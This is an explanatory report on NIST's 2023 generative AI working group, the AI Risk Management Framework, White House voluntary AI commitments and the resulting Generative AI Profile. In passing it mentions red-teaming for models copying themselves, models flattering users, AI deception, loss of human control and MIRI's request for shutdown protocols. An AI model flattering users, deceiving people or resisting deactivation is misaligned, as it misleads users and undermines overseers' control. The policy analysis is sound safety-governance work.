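# The Launch of the NIST Generative AI Public Working Group in June 2023

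## What was announced on 22 June 2023

On 22 June 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in her department, was starting the Generative AI Public Working Group (GAI-PWG). Generative AI produces content such as text, code, images, video or music. The group was open to volunteers from business and government. Its first task was to help NIST develop voluntary guidance on how organizations should manage the risks of generative AI.

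Generative AI had spread very fast by then. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was less than seven months old. NIST had published guidance on AI risk that January, but that guidance was for AI of every kind, from medical software to hiring tools. President Biden had met AI experts in San Francisco earlier that week, and the administration presented the new group as a follow-up to that meeting.

### NIST and the limits of its authority

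Congress founded the agency in 1901 because, by its own account (NIST, 2009), American industry had worse measurement facilities than Britain and Germany. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its staff work on things like atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records, and most of what they produce is useful because other people choose to rely on it.

NIST describes itself as "a non-regulatory federal agency". It neither regulates industries nor enforces mandatory standards, according to *NIST*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE. In U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, Congress told NIST to "advance" and "support" frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. That section does not let NIST inspect AI companies, fine them or keep their products off the market. Congress also barred NIST from using its AI risk framework to require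 any specific information technology product or service.

Other parts of government can make NIST's guidance compulsory. Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) that Congress should require federal agencies to use the framework when they design, buy or use AI. Such a requirement would have bound the agencies directly, but companies only if they wanted to sell to those agencies.

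### The AI Risk Management Framework

The guidance from January 2023 was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is essential context for the working group. Congress ordered NIST to develop the voluntary framework within two years in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline. The work took 18 months, and NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organizations.

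NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, within the laws and industry rules that already apply. So one company could release a system that another would hold back, even if both followed the framework carefully.

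The core of the framework is a set of outcomes for an organization to aim at, 72 in all, which NIST sorted into four functions:

- Govern: set the policies, responsibilities and working culture for handling AI risk. For example, a company keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
- Map: work out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. For example, the developers write down the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output.
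- Measure: test the system and track its risks. For example, evaluators check that it fails safely when someone pushes it beyond what it knows.
- Manage: decide what to do about the risks and do it. For example, managers make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

NIST did not mean this as a checklist or a fixed sequence of steps. It expected most users to put governance in place first, then map, then measure or manage, and to keep revisiting earlier work. Organizations with fewer resources could use only the parts they needed.

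That flexibility leaves each organization, whether a hospital buying diagnostic software or a start-up building a chatbot, to work out what the same 72 outcomes mean in its own case. NIST's remedy is the profile, a document that applies the framework to one setting, use or technology. Version 1.0 gives profiles for hiring and fair housing as examples. An organization can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it wants to, then plan how to close the gap.

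NIST also allowed for "cross-sectoral" profiles, which cover models or activities common to many industries, and gave the use of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as an example. In the roadmap that accompanies the framework, NIST listed profiles among its top priorities, again named large language models as a possible subject, and invited others to write profiles too. A generative AI profile was therefore a fairly natural next step. NIST asked a large group of outsiders to help with it in June 2023 and published the profile in July 2024.

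In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from version 1.0 of the framework, according to a notice now posted above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Workforce diversity has its own category under the govern function, so removing these references involves more than changing a few words. NIST says a revised version is in progress.

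### The press release

NIST and its parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce, each posted the announcement as a press release, in almost identical wording. The department's version, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New NIST Public Working Group on AI*, at one point mistakenly calls the AI RMF the "AI Risk Management Profile". The framework already existed, and the profile was the new document that the group would help with.

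NIST defined the group's subject as AI that can generate content "such as code, text, images, videos and music". This broad definition covers coding assistants, music generators and chatbots, which have quite different risks. The group was to look at the technology's opportunities as well as its problems, although NIST emphasized risk.

Raimondo said that President Biden wanted the country to "harness the enormous potential while managing the risks posed by AI", and that the existing framework could already help reduce harm from generative AI. The group would build on that framework with guidance for the organizations that develop, deploy and use the technology. She said these organizations "have a responsibility to ensure its trustworthiness".

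NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, called the group "especially timely considering the unprecedented speed, scale and potential impact of generative AI". She said NIST wanted to find and develop tools for understanding and managing the risks, and she hoped for "broad participation".

Anyone who wanted to join had to fill in an online form by 9 July, 17 days after the announcement. Members would work together in a shared online workspace and could choose whether to help write the generative AI profile. NIST's release gave no selection criteria, budget, maximum size or end date for the group. NIST repeated the call for members in an email bulletin to people who follow its AI work, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards, passed it on to its readers in *New NIST Public Working Group to Address Risks of Generative AI* (2023).

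NIST gave the group short-term, midterm and long-term goals. The group would first gather input on the profile, which was guidance on how organizations may use the AI RMF "to support development of generative AI technologies". In the midterm, it would "support NIST's work on testing, evaluation and measurement related to generative AI", including NIST's part in the AI Village at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. In the longer term, it would explore opportunities to make people more likely to use powerful generative AI productively on the "top challenges of our time", for example in health, the environment and climate change.

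Each goal is vaguer than the one before. The first has a definite product. The second ties the group to work NIST was doing anyway, with one named event. The third has no product, method or date. It is also the furthest from what NIST had planned, since NIST's roadmap included profiles and better testing among its priorities but not finding beneficial uses for AI.

### What a public working group is

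NIST did not define "public working group" in the release, but it said members would give "input", "help" NIST develop guidance and "support" its testing work. This wording suggests an open body of volunteers who contribute knowledge, drafts and comments to an agency, while the agency decides what to use, writes the final text and publishes it under its own name.

This makes the group much weaker than a regulator, which can write binding rules and punish those who break them. NIST has no such power over AI companies, so it could not give the group any.

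The group was also not a formal standards committee. Such committees, at bodies like the International Organization for Standardization, typically work towards consensus and then vote, and the organization that runs the process owns the standard. Congress treats standards development as a separate part of NIST's job, and the law that calls for the AI RMF also directs NIST to take part in developing AI standards through consensus-based processes open to all interested parties. NIST did not offer the working group's members a vote on the profile or say that it needed their agreement before publishing it.

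The working group's closest counterpart is an appointed advisory committee. One such committee, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, delivered its first report to the president on the same day. Congress had provided for it in the 2020 Act, and the Commerce Secretary chooses its members. It issues advice in its own name, and its report set out its recommendations and the subjects it planned to focus on over the next two years. Members of the working group, by contrast, signed themselves up, and their contributions went to NIST staff.

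This openness suited an agency facing a technology that changes by the month, because NIST could draw on people who were building and testing the systems without first appointing them. The weakness is that an outsider may find it hard to tell how much influence the members had. Unlike a committee's report, which presents the committee's own views, a NIST profile contains what NIST decided to publish, and a sentence in it could have come from a volunteer, NIST's staff or a later public comment.

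### The first reactions

Early coverage was brief and stayed close to the release. In five short paragraphs for Reuters, *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks*, Rami Ayyub (2023) described NIST as "nonregulatory" and noted as background that regulators "have been scrambling to draw up rules" for generative AI. He did not explicitly point out that the United States was asking for volunteers while other governments were talking about rules.

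*NIST launches new working group to tackle AI risks* (2023), published by Nextgov, a news outlet that covers federal government technology, gave more detail but got two things slightly wrong. It credited the announcement to the White House, but Raimondo had made it. It also described the long-term goal as finding ways for the federal government to use generative AI on health and environmental problems. The goal NIST announced had no such limits and covered productive use by anyone. Neither Reuters nor Nextgov quoted a critic or anyone outside government, so their reports are better evidence of how officials presented the group than of what experts thought of it.

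Law firms wrote about the launch for clients who had to decide whether to respond. Orrick's *Biden administration launches NIST working group on AI* (2023), published a week after the launch, summarized it neutrally. Wiley's *NIST Announces Generative AI Working Group* (2023) interpreted the launch as a sign that AI was a priority for the administration, since a cabinet secretary had announced it just after a presidential meeting on the subject. It also described the launch as part of wider government activity on AI that already involved Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the White House science office.

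Wiley, which advises companies on government advocacy, said that membership "could be an important opportunity to help shape future guidance". It had a business reason to present the group as a chance for influence, but the advice was reasonable. Voluntary guidance can become the standard that customers and courts use, or the starting point for a later law, and a company that helps with the first draft has a say before that happens. This favors organizations that can spare staff for unpaid work, which in generative AI probably means large companies more often than small charities or the people the systems affect.

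## Voluntary measures in the Biden administration's AI policy

The working group was one of several steps the Biden administration took on AI in 2023. The steps before October put no new legal duties on AI companies. That month, Biden signed an executive order that did, and that also gave NIST a deadline for its generative AI profile.

### From May to July 2023

On 4 May the White House announced three actions, according to the Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes. The Office of Management and Budget would publish a draft policy on how federal agencies use AI. Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would open their systems to public testing at the DEF CON hacking conference. NIST later named this event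 in the working group's midterm goal.

Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris also met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that month. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger."

On 20 June 2023, Biden met in San Francisco with eight experts from universities and advocacy groups, several of them known as critics of the big technology companies. They included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Before asking the reporters to leave, Biden (2023) said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* that social media had already shown the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards, and he called on Congress to pass a privacy law.

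NIST announced the working group two days after the meeting. That is very little time to plan a group with three stages of goals, so the meeting was probably the occasion for the launch rather than its cause. Fortune reported on the day of the meeting that the administration also wanted private companies to make commitments on AI risk, which it secured a month later.

### The company commitments

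On 21 July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight pledges. Five of them cover testing, security, information sharing and the marking of AI content:

- Testing: the companies would red-team major new models, which means having people try to make a model fail or cause harm. Independent experts would take part. The testers would look at weapons risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, and whether a model can copy itself.
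- Information sharing: they would tell each other and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would set up or join a forum for this.
- Security: they would restrict access to unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need in order to copy a model, and watch for insiders who might leak them. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
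- Marking AI content: they would develop watermarks or provenance data (information about where content came from) for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check whether their own system had made something.

The companies' other three pledges were to publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

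Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out gaps in the commitments. The pledge to mark AI-generated content leaves out text, which is what chatbots mostly produce. The companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or when it is acceptable to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta and most of the other companies disagreed about publishing weights.

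The pledges were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The testing pledge therefore did not cover any model the companies were selling at the time.

The White House changed the scope of the pledges in September 2023, when eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the pledges to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one. Otherwise, a company behind the leaders could have signed without ever releasing a model that the pledges covered. But the new version loosened the testing pledge, so companies had to test for the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July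 2024.

The White House called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

### How the commitments differed from the working group

| | Working group | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Volunteers advise NIST, and any organization may use the guidance | The companies that signed |
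| Who writes the text | NIST, drawing on the volunteers' contributions | The White House published one text, which every signatory accepted |
| How specific it is | The launch set goals for the group, and the guidance did not exist yet | Eight pledges, from concrete steps such as bug bounties to aims as broad as "protecting children" |
| What happens if a company ignores it | No penalty, and no broken promise | No penalty, but the company has broken a public promise |

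The last row is probably the most important. A company can ignore NIST's guidance without breaking a promise, but if it signs the commitments and then skips red-teaming, it has broken its word to the president, and journalists and researchers can point that out.

There is no sign of a formal link between the working group and the companies' voluntary commitments. NIST did not mention company commitments when it launched the group. In the July text, the White House named NIST's AI RMF as an example of the shared standards that companies could adopt through their forum, but it did not name the working group. The accompanying fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also omits the group, although it has a long list of the administration's AI work that includes the San Francisco meeting. The two projects came from the same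 administration and shared some subjects, such as testing, but otherwise ran separately.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) required the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to develop "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

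NIST had been working on such a document for four months. Before the order, it could have delayed or dropped the profile. The president's order required NIST to finish it by a set date and to coordinate with other departments, including Energy and Homeland Security.

On its page about the executive order assignment, NIST wrote that the working group's work on a profile "supports fulfilling this EO assignment" and that it would combine this work with responses to a public request for information. The clause that made the assignment does not mention the group. NIST published the finished profile on the day of the deadline, and the order did not require any company to use it.

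Other parts of the order were compulsory. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These requirements overlapped with the July pledges on testing and security, but they covered fewer models and were imposed under the Defense Production Act.

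Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to include the AI RMF in its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told officials to then take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. So the administration saw NIST's voluntary framework as a possible basis for binding rules in at least one area.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in a new order reproduced by Counsel Stack, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The revocation ended the instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports from AI developers. It did not by itself withdraw the AI RMF or the profile, both of which NIST had already published. NIST's announcement of the working group is still online, and NIST updated the page in April 2026.

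Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the company commitments were never part of the order and that the revocation did not undo them. Somewhat oddly, these unenforceable commitments outlasted reporting duties that the government could enforce.

### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of this approach argue that it is fast, draws on expertise the government lacks, can win broad agreement, and needs no new law.

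The White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies within about a month of the San Francisco meeting, far less time than NIST had needed to develop the AI RMF. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who said the commitments also let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

This speed led to vague wording. For example, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that a company could arguably keep its pledge to reward people who report flaws even if its bug bounty left out many of the problems its models have.

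One argument for voluntary measures is that nobody could have written precise rules in 2023, because the necessary tests did not exist. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on the AI RMF, said in TechTarget's *U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study* that companies claimed to know how to test their products but had no standardized way of doing it. She described NIST's biggest challenge as "doing it fast and doing it right". The lack of tests is a good reason to begin with guidance, but it becomes a weaker reason as the tests improve.

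Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), wrote that there was no straightforward way to find all of a model's dangerous capabilities. He therefore welcomed the voluntary commitments, which emphasized outside testing and sharing best practices. However, the people who know most about these models tend to work for the companies that build them, and those companies have an interest in guidance that matches what they already do.

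NIST can point to its consultations with people outside industry. Tabassi said that her team had made a deliberate effort to consult psychologists and sociologists on the AI RMF, and that one of its best listening sessions was with students at Howard University. But NIST also needs enough staff to check what companies tell it, and its budget has been falling.

According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), Congress cut NIST's research funding from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal year 2024. Up to $10 million of the $857 million was for the new AI Safety Institute. AIP reported that NIST froze hiring, took on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programs. In an April 2024 letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped organize, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work.

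NIST director Locascio told lawmakers the next month that the work would be "very, very tough" without more money for AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024). By early 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 jobs in about a year, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

Volunteers cost little, which makes a public working group attractive to a short-staffed agency like NIST. But NIST employees still have to read the volunteers' contributions and recognize which ones are self-serving. A staff shortage therefore makes company influence a bigger problem, even if NIST keeps formal control of the text.

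Voluntary measures appeared to have broad support. Competitors with very different businesses signed the same pledges, and the White House consulted 20 other governments about them. Support for voluntary standards continued under President Trump, whose Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted a "light-touch model" for AI based on standards, Fortune (2025) reported.

The commitments do not settle when a company should hold a model back, and agreement is easier to reach when a text leaves out the hardest questions. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear whether the commitments would help or hinder later regulation. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg was more hopeful, saying in remarks quoted by Transformer that they had become a foundation for work with governments around the world. Amazon had signed the commitments, so Kellogg's view is not neutral, but a common starting point does have some value.

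The administration also needed no new law. The president can ask companies for promises, and NIST already had the authority to write guidance. But a company can ignore either one without penalty. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that bad publicity has some of the deterrent effect of a penalty. The July commitments are a fairly good test of how large that effect is, because the promises were public and the companies were under close scrutiny.

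### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check so far. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

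The average company met 53% of the indicators. (The figure is 54% in the published paper's abstract but 53.3% in its results, which matches the average of the individual scores.) OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

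Scores also varied a lot between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI content, but this average is misleading because Wang and colleagues automatically gave the points to companies that make no audio or image models. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

The lowest score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, both lower than any other score. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they give zero in their text and full marks in their detailed scores.

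Some of the information-sharing scores depended on companies' ties to NIST. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the institute.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so a company that scored zero could have either neglected a commitment or acted on it without saying so.

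Some scores may be too generous because the researchers gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard. OpenAI got full marks for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although Transformer had reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed its practice between the two assessments, or the researchers may have applied a looser test.

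The study also cannot show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic might well have red-teamed their models without promising the president they would. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it has done, for example after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference.

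## The short-term goal: a generative AI profile

The working group's first goal was met on 26 July 2024, 13 months after the group's launch, when NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions for managing them. NIST sorted the actions under the AI RMF's four functions, so an organization that already uses the framework can add them to its existing practices.

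### Who took part

The group had more than 2,500 members by April 2024, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. The figure includes members whether or not they wrote or commented on anything. Nine NIST staff led the work in the group's online workspace.

In the finished profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST calls the group "an open, transparent, and collaborative process". The group was certainly open, but its work is less transparent to readers of the profile, who cannot tell who contributed what or how often NIST rejected a suggestion. NIST thanks by name the nine leads and the eight staff members and guest researchers who worked on the document, but it names no volunteers and does not mark which passages came from them.

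It is also unclear who chose the group's subjects. NIST writes in the introduction that the group's focus "was limited to" four topics, as if someone had set them in advance. In Appendix A it writes that the topics emerged as themes from the consultation. Either way, they shaped the whole document. Appendix A covers them as follows:

- Governance: the policies, oversight and controls an organization uses to manage generative AI. Many can be the ones it already has for other AI, such as audits, rules on acceptable use and protection for whistleblowers. Governance also covers models and data bought from other companies.
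- Content provenance: information about where content came from and how someone made or altered it. Techniques include watermarks and metadata, which is information stored with a file, such as its creator and date. NIST warns of trade-offs, since a watermark that is harder to remove may take more computing power.
- Pre-deployment testing: measuring what a system can do, where it fails and what harm it could cause before people start using it. NIST is critical of current methods. A model that passes a professional licensing exam, for example, may still be unreliable in that profession.
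- Incident disclosure: recording, reporting and sharing information about cases in which an AI system contributed to harm. The harm can be to people's health, their rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment.

NIST also recommends involving people outside the development team in testing, through surveys, trials in realistic conditions or red-teaming. It suggests that experts and ordinary users can both do red-teaming, and that AI can help them.

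### From the group's input to the final text

According to a timeline in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), NIST asked the public in December 2023 for information on several of its assignments under Executive Order 14110, including the profile, and accepted replies until February 2024. NIST therefore had two sets of outside contributions to draw on when it published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024.

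According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the agency also planned to use the group's work for a separate document on synthetic content, meaning content that AI has created or altered. A draft of that document came out on the same day and covered watermarking and metadata in more detail.

The public had until 2 June to comment on the draft profile. NIST lists 82 submissions, from companies such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the National Fair Housing Alliance, music industry bodies and the attorney general of Tennessee together with 13 states. NIST's editorial board approved the final text on 25 July, which left less than eight weeks to read the comments and revise a long document.

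NIST cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 in the draft to just over 200 in the final text, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

The department announced 13 risks in April and 12 in July, but it probably miscounted in April, because the draft seems to have listed only 12. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) refers to the draft's risks by number, from 1 to 12.

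The final 12 are:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a system presents confidently, often called hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: for example threats, or advice on self-harm.
- Data privacy: leaks and misuse of personal data, including facts a model works out about someone.
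- Environmental impacts: the effects of the computing needed to train and run models.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
- Information integrity: false or misleading content on a large scale, whether deliberate or not.
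- Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: including sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent.
- Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody checked properly.

NIST changed some of the categories between the draft and the final text. The draft grouped toxic content with bias, and Murray and colleagues pointed out that this overlapped with the category for dangerous recommendations. NIST then put hateful content with dangerous and violent content and left bias with homogenization. This is close to what Murray and colleagues had suggested, although other commenters may have made the same point.

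### An example: incident disclosure

NIST notes in Appendix A that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collect them, but each has its own criteria for inclusion, and some use the amount of media coverage an incident gets. NIST argues that more standardized reports would make it easier to trace harm to its source and prevent it from happening again.

One action that follows from this is GV-4.3-002, the second action under subcategory 4.3 of the govern function. That subcategory covers testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. In this action, NIST suggests that an organization decide what an incident report must contain at minimum, and it offers nine fields as a starting point.

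Imagine a hospital that uses a chatbot to summarize patient records. NIST itself mentions the danger that an invented detail in such a summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. If the hospital adopted NIST's nine fields, a report might look like this:

| Field | What the hospital might record |
|---|---|
| System ID | A number that the reporting software generates |
| Title | Summary listed an allergy the patient does not have |
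| Reporter | The nurse who noticed it |
| System or source | The summary tool, with the version of the model behind it |
| Data reported | The false summary and the original record |
| Date of incident | The day the tool produced the summary |
| Description | What the nurse saw, and what staff did next |
| Impact | The patient got a less suitable antibiotic for a day |
| Stakeholders impacted | The patient and the treating doctor |

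("Data reported" may be a typing error for "date reported", since the next field is the date of the incident. In that case the hospital would enter the day the nurse filed the report.)

To carry out the action, the hospital would have to agree on the form, tell staff when to use it and put someone in charge of the completed reports. This would take little effort, and it would help the hospital notice if the same model kept making the same mistake.

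But the hospital could do all of it without telling anyone outside. Other actions cover disclosure. In GV-2.1-001, for example, NIST suggests procedures for communicating incidents to the people they affect, possibly through a public database. All of this is voluntary, except where a law already requires a report.

The example also shows a problem with how NIST labeled the actions. Each one has tags for the risks it addresses, and GV-4.3-002 has only one, information security. A hospital that searched for actions against confabulation would miss it, although confabulation is what went wrong here. Murray and colleagues had complained about inconsistent tags in the draft, including an action tagged "Unknowns", which was not on the list of risks. The final text still has an action with an unlisted tag, "Civil Rights violations".

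### What the profile leaves out

NIST says that the profile's actions mainly address the group's four topics and that the profile does not cover speculative risks from more advanced systems.

Because the profile covers only four topics, its suggested actions have gaps. It suggests actions for 15 of the 19 subcategories in the govern function. The four it omits include training staff and making executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, both of which seem just as important for generative AI as for any other kind. Energy use is part of one of the 12 risks but belongs to none of the four topics. NIST says that the general guidance in the AI RMF still applies and that it may add the missing subcategories later. This is reasonable, but an organization needs to use the profile together with the AI RMF.

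The exclusion of speculative risks was more controversial. Several groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI commented on the draft, including Apollo Research, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Apollo Research had also replied to NIST's earlier request for information, stressing that AI systems should be "safe, reliable and steerable", especially in settings like energy grids and hospitals.

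MIRI's main request in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) was a separate category for misalignment, which it defined as a system's goals or behavior failing to match human values, intentions or expectations. The draft mentioned misaligned goals only under human-AI configuration. MIRI objected that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when there is no problem in how people interact with it, and that misalignment calls for different tests and safeguards. It proposed limiting human-AI configuration to problems such as overreliance and emotional attachment.

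NIST's final definition of human-AI configuration matches MIRI's narrower one almost item for item, but NIST did not create the new category MIRI had proposed. As a result, the list of risks no longer includes misaligned goals, which is presumably the opposite of what MIRI wanted.

Murray and colleagues, who were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford but wrote in their own names, asked for six more risks:

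- job losses from automation
- persuasion and deception by AI systems
- accidents
- many failures at once, because many organizations rely on the same model
- loss of human control over AI
- election interference

NIST made none of these a separate category, though its introduction to the risks briefly mentions effects on labor markets and the danger of everyone relying on one model.

NIST did this because it wanted to focus on risks for which there was already empirical evidence. It chose risks based on the evidence available in mid-2024 rather than on how bad the outcome would be, and said that future updates might add more risks. There is a decent practical case for this, since most users of the profile are organizations like banks and hospitals that buy AI from someone else and can do little about the goals of a future model.

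But NIST did not apply the test evenly. It included the weapons risk even though it describes that risk largely in terms of what AI may do in the future, and cites research which found that language models gave people planning biological attacks little help beyond what a search engine offers. MIRI could point to models telling users what they seem to want to hear, a form of misalignment that already existed. This is some evidence that misalignment is a present problem, but much weaker evidence for the catastrophic outcomes that worried MIRI most.

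Critics also wanted NIST to be firmer about when a company should stop work on a system. MIRI asked that developers of systems capable of large-scale harm make a positive case for safety before continuing. Murray and colleagues wanted developers to specify which capabilities would make them pause. In the final text, NIST suggests that organizations set minimum thresholds for approving a release and "devise a plan to halt" work on a system whose risks are unacceptable. NIST lets each organization set the thresholds and decide which risks are unacceptable, as it does in the rest of the AI RMF.

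NIST seems to have incorporated at least one criticism directly into the text. MIRI recommended protocols to ensure that "GAI systems are able to be deactivated when necessary", and the same words appear in action GV-1.7-001. NIST left out the rest of MIRI's sentence, about doing this even when there are strong incentives not to. MIRI's influence is easier to trace than that of the working group's members because its comment is public.

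The length of the draft bothered people too. It marked some subcategories as "foundational", but Murray and colleagues noted that several hundred actions still had that status. They wanted NIST to label individual actions as core or non-core, and to separate those an organization could take immediately from those that depended on immature technology. NIST shortened the list but did not add these labels, so a small company still has to work out for itself which of the 200 actions to do first.

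### What became of the profile

The profile now has some legal force in Texas. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which became law in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. Section 552.105 names the Generative AI Profile in one of the defenses a company can use if the state's attorney general sues it.

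A company can use this defense only if it discovered the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the profile or another recognized risk framework. Following the profile is not enough by itself. The defense still gives companies something NIST could not, a reason to follow the profile and keep records showing that they did.

Texas lawmakers referred to the "most recent version" of the profile, so any change NIST makes could affect the defense, and changes are quite possible. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove certain references from the AI RMF. That instruction didn't include the profile, but the profile covers the same subjects. Misinformation is central to the information integrity risk, carbon emissions come up under environmental impacts, and NIST lists workforce diversity among its governance tools. If NIST applied that instruction to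 the profile, it would have to rewrite at least two of the 12 risks.

NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026, according to a notice above its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and the notice gave no completion date. NIST has continued to write profiles in the meantime. In April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject.

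NIST also returned to AI incidents on 14 May 2026, when it held a workshop on managing them, attended by more than 400 people. That November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the results. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST pages have used for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST gave the AI Action Plan as the reason for this work and did not mention the working group.

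The participants discussed some of the problems NIST had described in Appendix A two years earlier, such as how to divide responsibility for an incident among a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the users. NIST now plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and may write new ones for model developers. It still lists sharing information about incidents as future work.

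## The later goals: testing and beneficial uses

The working group's midterm goal was to support NIST's work on testing, evaluation and measurement. NIST did not define these terms in the announcement, and people often use them interchangeably, but they are different steps:

- Testing is running a system under chosen conditions to see what it does. For example, a tax agency puts 500 questions to a chatbot.
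- Measurement is putting a number on the result, ideally with its uncertainty. The chatbot gets 8% of the questions wrong, give or take about two percentage points.
- Evaluation is judging what the result means for a particular purpose. An error rate of 8% may be fine if trained staff check every answer, but not if taxpayers rely on the answers directly.

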